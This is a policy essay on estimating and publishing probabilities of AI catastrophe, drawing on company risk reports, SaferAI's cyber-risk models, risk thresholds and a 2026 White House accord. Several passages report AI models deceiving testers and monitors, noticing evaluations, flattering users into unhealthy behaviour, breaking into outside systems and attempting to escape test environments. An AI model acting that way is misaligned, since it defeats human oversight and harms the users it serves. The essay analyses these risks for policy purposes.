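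A range looks less precise than a single figure, and "10–20%, with low confidence" is hard to mistake for a measurement. But people can still repeat the range without its conditions. If Annex A had said that some experts saw a 10–20% chance of extinction or societal collapse, assuming no new safeguards, a newspaper could have reported that the government put the chance of AI killing everyone at one in five. City AM changed the source and the outcome even with a verbal estimate, and a number would have made the error more memorable. The headline "We can't rule it out" is vague, but nobody will later quote it as the official probability.

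There is less support for the fear that numbers cause alarm. In another of their experiments, Juanchich and colleagues told 802 people about the chance of 3°C of warming, using "unlikely", "a small probability", "10–33%" or a statement that it would likely not happen. Concern did not differ significantly between the versions. People who saw the numerical range also thought more scientists agreed with the forecast than people who saw "unlikely" did. However, extinction might provoke a stronger reaction than warming.

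On the evidence so far, words alone are a poor substitute for numbers for conveying small probabilities. The objection about lost conditions is still serious, because none of these experiments tested what people remember or repeat.

### A test using AI documents

These experiments used intelligence reports, climate forecasts or phrases without context. People's interpretations of likelihood words partly depend on how severe the outcome is, so the results could differ for AI catastrophe. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty.

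Researchers could show officials, journalists and members of the public the sentences on existential risk and loss of control from Annex A and the International AI Safety Report. Each person would see one of three versions: the original wording, the same wording with a numerical range in brackets, or the range alone. The versions with numbers would also state the outcome, the period and whose estimate it was.

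The researchers would need to know the right answer. For an intelligence report they can use the official scale, but Annex A summarises expert opinions that the Office never published as numbers, so the researchers would have to ask the experts what percentages they had in mind. Participants would also need a way to answer "one in a million". The slider in the 2019 study did not allow this because it moved in steps of one percentage point.

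They would then measure three things:

- how closely readers' estimates match what the experts meant
- how solid readers think the evidence is
- whether readers who summarise the passage a week later still mention the source, the period and the conditions

If readers of the original wording came close to the experts' figures, official authors could reasonably use words alone. If the bracketed numbers brought readers much closer without making the evidence seem stronger or the conditions easier to forget, the case for words alone would be very weak. Numbers might also improve understanding on the day but lead to worse summaries a week later. Governments would then have reason to put numbers in the full assessment, where the conditions are on the same page, and leave them out of the press release.

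## Whether the risk can be estimated well enough for official use

Printing a percentage beside a likelihood word helps readers only if somebody can estimate the probability. The RAND researchers who assessed global catastrophes for the US government expected to have low confidence in any estimate for AI, and the International AI Safety Report found no agreed method for estimating the risk of loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice still requires companies to estimate that risk. Companies have now had more than a year of practice, so both the doubts and the requirement can be compared with results.

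An estimate can be useful to officials without being precise. But two teams with the same evidence should reach roughly similar answers, and later events should be able to show that an answer was wrong.

### What companies have published

The Code rarely requires companies to publish their estimates, so some may have given the EU's AI Office percentages that nobody else has seen.

In public, the leading companies mostly use tiers. OpenAI's framework distinguishes "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind's defines "critical capability levels". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares several of these frameworks with the Code. The versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks it uses are older than the Code, so the Code's drafters were partly writing down what companies already did.

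Anthropic has gone further and published overall ratings of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* covered all its models, including those used only internally, and took safeguards into account. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

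| Published | Danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
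| February 2026 | New types of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February summary contains no probabilities. Readers can see that the misalignment rating rose in August, but not whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

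Evan Hubinger, one of two internal reviewers of the October report, later estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. This is consistent with the report's "very low" rating, which applied only to one company's models in mid-2025, while his estimate covers ten years of models from every developer.

In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This is the report's one relevant percentage. It is a relative change, like the factor of 100 that Bengio gave the US Senate, so it does not show how large the risk is.

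By August Anthropic had written its reasoning as a formula. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that the company divided the expected harm among several types of misalignment and treated each as the product of three terms, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. But Anthropic mostly rated these terms in words. For severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, the post lists the likelihood that it exists as "very low" and the likelihood that the safeguards fail as "somewhat low", with no rating for the harm.

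Terms such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied until someone assigns them numbers, and the product depends on the numbers chosen. If "very low" means 0.01% and "somewhat low" means 10%, the product is 0.001%. If they mean 1% and 30%, it is 0.3%, which is 300 times as high.

Much of the argument also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be able to secretly undermine its oversight. If the claim is wrong, the fact that staff have not seen severe misalignment is only weak evidence that there is none.

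Outside reviewers can test the reasoning behind a verbal rating more easily than the rating itself. METR had access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. But without a range for "very low", nobody could say by how much the rating might be wrong. Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

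### The missing state of the art

The Code tells companies to use methods that are at least state of the art. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

They explain the difficulty by comparing AI with nuclear power. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of reactor accidents using fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts put a probability on every branch and combine the probabilities.

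Both diagrams require a fairly complete list of ways to fail. A pump can fail in a limited number of ways, but people use a language model for many kinds of tasks in settings that its developer never tested, and its wrong answers can look correct. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation in which assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. The result is less exact than a reactor study, but another assessor can check it.

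The tests that such methods rely on are also incomplete. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for the Code's four compulsory risks as "still in development".

The AI Office met the taskforce of signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information about models in real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For example, a company could count how often users get past its safeguards in a month. Such counts should considerably improve estimates of misuse. They would help less with estimating the risk of a single, irreversible loss of control, unless smaller failures come first.

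### From a test score to an estimate of damage

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to produce the kind of numbers that companies avoid. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

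The work had five main steps:

1. The team estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.
2. It divided each attack into stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious software, and multiplied the stages' probabilities to get the chance of success.
3. It chose two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent an AI model's ability, and ranked five tasks from each by difficulty.
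4. It asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty.
5. A computer drew random values from the experts' ranges many times over and combined them into a distribution of yearly damage.

Producing these estimates takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on a single scenario about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers.

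In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. The estimates were again significantly higher for an AI model that could do all the selected tasks.

The size of the increase is much less certain. SaferAI used both human and AI estimators for the ransomware scenario, and the humans estimated larger increases, more than ten times larger in the most extreme case. The two groups' probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average. The groups disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the AI's answers were up to 70% lower. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 100%, the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Errors in the four factors also multiply, so doubling every factor makes the estimated damage 16 times higher.

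The human experts also disagreed with one another. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured whether experts did this and found correlations from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Another, apparently without noticing, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

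The method can also produce misleading results. In two scenarios, the models showed current AI reducing the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools could get in attackers' way, but the team also found a statistical cause. It calculated the average of quantities such as the damage per attack as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

In an invented example, an attack without AI most likely costs its victim $1 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $19.5 million and an average of $4 million. For the same attack with AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely cost to $1.2 million but gives a much narrower range, $0.5 million to $1.9 million. The average falls to $1.2 million even though the expert thinks a typical attack now does more damage. An official who saw only the averages would conclude that AI had made the attack less harmful.

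The fourth step, from test scores to real attacks, is the weakest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data links the two, so the experts have to imagine how much a model that solves a certain puzzle would help a ransomware gang. Uplift studies could measure the effect directly, but they are expensive, no one can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers, and they cannot test models that do not exist yet.

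The results also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study that covered only one step of a phishing attack, made the same assumption. A company under the Code has to compare the risk with and without its safeguards, so it would also have to estimate how often those safeguards fail. SaferAI's models also largely leave out improvements in defence, which could make the estimates too high.

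SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Still, the numbers showed, as a rating of "low" could not have, that the human and AI estimators disagreed mainly about quantities, which police and insurers may be able to narrow down with data.

### Attacks with and without precedents

Criminals constantly launch cyber attacks, so SaferAI could start with a rough estimate of the damage they cause without AI. The records are poor even for these attacks, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and companies often don't disclose that they were hacked.

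Biological attacks are much rarer. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses casualties from major events since 1975 to help estimate expected casualties per incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines yearly risk as the number of attacks times the chance of success times the harm per successful attack. For biology, it develops only the chance of success and assigns no values to the other two. A reader could therefore learn how much an AI model helps a would-be attacker without learning how many people will attack.

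*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's general approach, which starts from historical rates, but loss of control has no past cases. This is a practical obstacle because the cyber experts mostly judged how much AI would change an existing danger. Without AI, the risk of losing control of AI is zero, and multiplying zero gives no useful answer, so experts would have to estimate the probability from scratch.

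| | Cyber attacks | Biological attacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Very many, poorly recorded | A few major events | None |
| Main gap | How much AI helps | How many people will try | Probability of almost every step |
| What modelling has produced | Expected yearly damage, with gaps of more than tenfold | Chance of success, or casualties per incident | Rough damage figures for some scenarios |

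*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that analysts struggle to model how the steps of an AI scenario depend on one another. This dependence matters particularly for loss of control. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three 0.1% of the time. But a model that can deceive its testers can probably deceive its monitors too. If the safeguards always failed together, the chance would be 10%, which is 100 times as high.

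Some researchers have responded by studying how control could be lost instead of estimating how likely that is. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered step-by-step probability models and fault trees but chose two other methods, which examine who is supposed to control an AI system, how their instructions could go wrong, and how everyday working practices could gradually become unsafe. This may be more useful than a percentage to an official who wants to strengthen oversight, but it does not help one who needs to compare loss of control with a pandemic.

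Severity is a little easier to estimate than probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* puts the damage from one published scenario, an AI-driven conflict between the US and China, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. It estimates $100 trillion to $140 trillion for an engineered pandemic released by a hostile AI. These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. One of the pandemic calculations values each death at $50,000, and using $10 million instead would make that result 200 times larger. But this value is stated, so anyone who disagrees with it can substitute another.

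### What researchers say is missing

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science" (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, helped to write this research agenda, which updates one from an April 2025 conference in Singapore.

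Casper and Mindermann see progress since the first edition. Researchers have begun to measure abilities that an AI system might need before people could lose control of it, such as copying itself to other computers, resisting shutdown and improving the software around it. The two treat the results as early evidence about these individual abilities and do not think current systems could cause a full loss of control.

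Several things are missing between those measurements and a probability:

- Tests that a model cannot recognise. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, noticed that Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.
- An upper limit on bad behaviour. The worst thing that testers find shows only that a model can be at least that bad. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour.
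- Good measurements of a model's tendencies. A model may be able to evade oversight but hardly ever try.
- Agreed thresholds for how much of a dangerous ability is too much.

More testing alone would not provide an upper limit for very rare failures. Suppose a company runs 10,000 realistic, independent tests and the model never tries to escape control. The company could then be 95% confident that the chance of an attempt per use is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300 attempts over a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. Even three million tests would not be enough if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

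The Singapore agenda's definition of loss of control also covers very different events, and an overall probability would have to include all of them. A single AI system might escape, people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or institutions might hand over power so slowly that nobody notices a turning point. Analysts can learn something about the risk of escape by testing whether a model resists shutdown, but almost nothing about a slow handover of power.

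### Evidence that could change an official refusal

Accurate forecasts in a related field would help to answer RAND's objection that there is too little data and rigorous modelling. SaferAI or a government agency could publish a forecast of next year's ransomware damage, then compare it with figures from insurers and police. If the method failed there, nobody should trust it for loss of control. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because there are records of past cybercrime but none of how a future AI system behaves. It would at least show that experts can judge what a test score means in practice.

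The forecasts of risk tiers that the Code requires could provide another record, if the AI Office published how accurate they were.

The International AI Safety Report could look for a reliable method by having three teams independently estimate the probability of one precisely defined event from the same evidence. The event might be that, by the end of 2030, an AI system runs on stolen computers for a month despite efforts to stop it. If the estimates were within a factor of three, they would be good enough to report as a range. If they ran from one in 100,000 to one in ten, the report would have a much better reason than it has now to leave out a number, and it could include which steps in the estimates caused the gap.

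Near misses may be the most valuable evidence, because they are the closest thing to past cases. If every developer reported events like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, analysts could count how many barriers each model got past and identify what stopped it. Fifty escape attempts stopped at the first barrier would suggest a much smaller danger than five that reached the last. The reporting duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois could supply some of these reports, if the authorities collect them in a comparable form.

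The UK's Government Office for Science argued in 2026 that even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so none of this would fully satisfy it. It might reconsider if several years of incidents all fitted scenarios that officials had already written down, such as those in the science department's AI risk register. Its case for refusing to use numerical probabilities would become stronger if incidents kept falling outside those scenarios.

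Evidence could also count against the EU's position. The AI Office receives estimates from several companies with broadly similar models. If one company calls a loss of control "unlikely", another puts it at one in a million, and neither can use its test results to explain the difference, the Office is collecting opinions. It could then stop asking for an overall probability of loss of control for now and require companies to report the parts they can measure.

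## Whether a published probability would change official decisions

Even a reliable estimate of the risk from AI would be of little use to a government that would make the same decision at 0.1% as at 10%. In some industries, probabilities do change decisions. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer whose estimate is higher has to change the design.

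### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes similar limits for AI. A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. For example, a government might decide that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyber attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards.

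AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set them, in three steps:

1. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts build a risk model of the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. They use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without more safeguards.

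If the limit for a deadly biological attack is 0.1% a year and analysts expect ten serious attempts a year, each attempt can have a success rate of at most about 0.01%. The capability threshold is the test score at which analysts think a model would raise the success rate to that level.

Setting the risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a regulator be equally strict about biological weapons and cyber attacks. Without a common unit, two capability thresholds that look similar could allow very different risks.

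The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its regulator or run more tests, but would not automatically have to stop. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

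### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU met at the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds.

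The ministers' examples were abilities, such as evading human oversight or helping non-state groups make chemical weapons. The ministers did not mention a maximum probability. They also asked when the risk would be severe without safeguards, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable with them.

Sixteen AI developers came closer to addressing that question at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), where they committed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and most chose capabilities. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% on a criterion for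 stating risk tolerance in terms of scenarios and probabilities.

No government appears to have set a numerical risk threshold for AI since the Seoul summit. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds that followed the summit as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. The numbers governments have put into law measure other things, such as computing power, deaths or damage. The EU lets each company decide what risk it will accept.

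Governments could copy a limit from another industry, as most regulators seem to have done, but existing limits vary by industry and country. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

A limit borrowed from another industry could also have awkward results. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

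In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance, if AI progress is slow, of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is about 0.02% a year, which makes each person's yearly risk of death at least one in 50,000, in the middle zone. If progress is rapid, the median estimate is 1%, which makes the yearly risk about one in 4,000, a level the nuclear industry would consider unacceptable. The comparison is rough because the nuclear limit applies to a single plant and the survey covers all AI. A government might also accept more risk from AI because it expects greater benefits. But under a rule like this one, the decision would depend on which of the two estimates the government used.

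### A break-even example

Most policy decisions have no fixed limit of this kind, and officials have to compare costs with benefits. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a harm H. If the harm has probability p without the measure, the expected benefit is p × f × H, so the measure is worth taking when

p > C / (f × H).

In this invented example, H is a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage, and the costs and probabilities cover the next ten years. One expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%.

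| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Break-even probability | Expert at 0.1% | Expert at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of new models | $100 million | 5% | 0.04% | Yes | Yes |
| Much stricter security at AI companies | $20 billion | 20% | 2% | No | Yes |
| A halt to frontier development | $1.5 trillion | 60% | 50% | No | No |

The two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, but they disagree only about security, because only its break-even probability lies between their estimates. If a measure removes 20% of the risk, both would support it at any cost below $1 billion and oppose it above $100 billion, and they would disagree at costs in between.

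An official deciding on the security measure needs good reason to think that the probability is above or below 2%, but not a precise figure. A published range of 3–15% would be enough, but 0.5–5% would not, because it includes 2%. The official also needs to know how well the measure works. If stricter security removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 20% and both experts would reject the measure.

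The result changes if the harm is human extinction. At $10 million per life, H is $80 quadrillion, and the break-even probability for the halt falls to about one in 32,000. Both experts should then support the halt, so publishing either estimate would not change the decision. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and still opposes a halt must disagree with something else in the calculation. They might think that a halt would fail, that it would cost far more in lost medical advances, or that governments should not multiply small probabilities by very large losses.

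### Acting without an agreed probability

Governments have already acted on AI without agreeing on a probability, through model tests and through state laws that combine severity thresholds with reporting duties. These measures impose a small enough burden that people with very different estimates can support them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which builds on the work of Koessler and colleagues, offers some support for this approach. It estimates the damage from AI-enabled cyber attacks and proposes a minimum threshold for every AI company. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete, even once, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so, but two released in April 2026 have. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in the more recent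 of two evaluations.

The paper bases this threshold on the change from no successes to some, and states that the threshold would still apply if the damage estimate changed. Officials could therefore adopt it while still disagreeing about how much harm to expect.

They would need the estimate for the next decision, which is who may use the model. Under the paper's central assumptions, public access would add roughly $67 billion in damage a year, so a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added damage below $1 billion. If public access would actually add only a tenth as much damage, cutting exposure to 15% would be enough, and many more customers could have access. The inputs are the paper's own illustrative assumptions, so they aren't yet a sound basis for access rules, but they show that a better estimate could change how many customers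 get access.

Capability thresholds also imply a judgement about probability. A regulator that requires safeguards only when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to people building biological weapons accepts whatever risk exists below that point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says such thresholds use capabilities as a proxy for risk, and contrasts them with the limit in aviation. Jackson and colleagues add that "meaningful uplift" is too imprecise to enforce consistently. One company could apply the phrase to a 5% improvement in a novice's chances and another to a fivefold improvement.

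### The White House Accord and the June order

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that developers of frontier models should establish:

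- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports any probability or limit on risk in the accord. Past events seem to have mattered more. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this request to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed, so nobody had to estimate whether such break-ins would occur.

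The accord was also easy to sign because it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". People with very different views of the danger could therefore accept it, as they could the model tests in the break-even example. Dario Amodei, whose company had just warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done.

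A number could become important when the auditors begin work. If they find that a company's monitoring misses one in 100 attempts by a model to leave its test environment, they can report that figure, but they need a standard to decide whether it is good enough. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may end up choosing that standard themselves. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Compulsory controls would probably cost more, and lawmakers would have more reason to ask how much risk the controls removed.

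It is harder to tell whether likelihood played any part in an earlier decision, the executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aims, which include protecting information systems against external threats and American intellectual property against theft. None of the quoted aims refers to the probability of a catastrophe.

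The government then developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under the order but kept it confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), campaigners asked Trump in September to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot know whether reviewers estimate likelihoods, use capability thresholds or judge each model separately.

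### Records that would show whether a number mattered

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent, as US regulators use numerical safety goals to help judge whether existing plants need new safety requirements. A reader can then compare the decision with the goal and the estimated risk.

For AI, officials would need to write down several things before making a decision:

- the estimate, with its outcome, period and assumptions about policy
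- the cost of the measure and how much of the risk it should remove
- the break-even probability
- what they would do if the estimate were above or below it

The timing matters because an official who has already chosen a policy can easily find a probability that supports it. Governments could keep sensitive parts secret for a few years, as long as they recorded them at the time.

The best evidence that an estimate influenced a decision would be that the decision changed when the estimate did, while other conditions stayed much the same. For example, a government might plan the $20 billion security measure when its estimate is 4%, then drop it when better evidence lowers the estimate to 0.5%. If the estimate fell only to 3%, keeping the measure would be consistent with using the estimate, because 3% is still above the break-even of 2%. If the government kept the measure at 0.5% without giving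 another reason, it probably decided on other grounds.

Researchers could also compare governments that have the same test results and similar costs but different probability estimates. If those with higher estimates consistently adopted more expensive safeguards, the estimates might be influencing their decisions. But a government that already wanted strict rules might choose more pessimistic experts, so researchers would need to check whether the estimate or the preference for strict rules came first.
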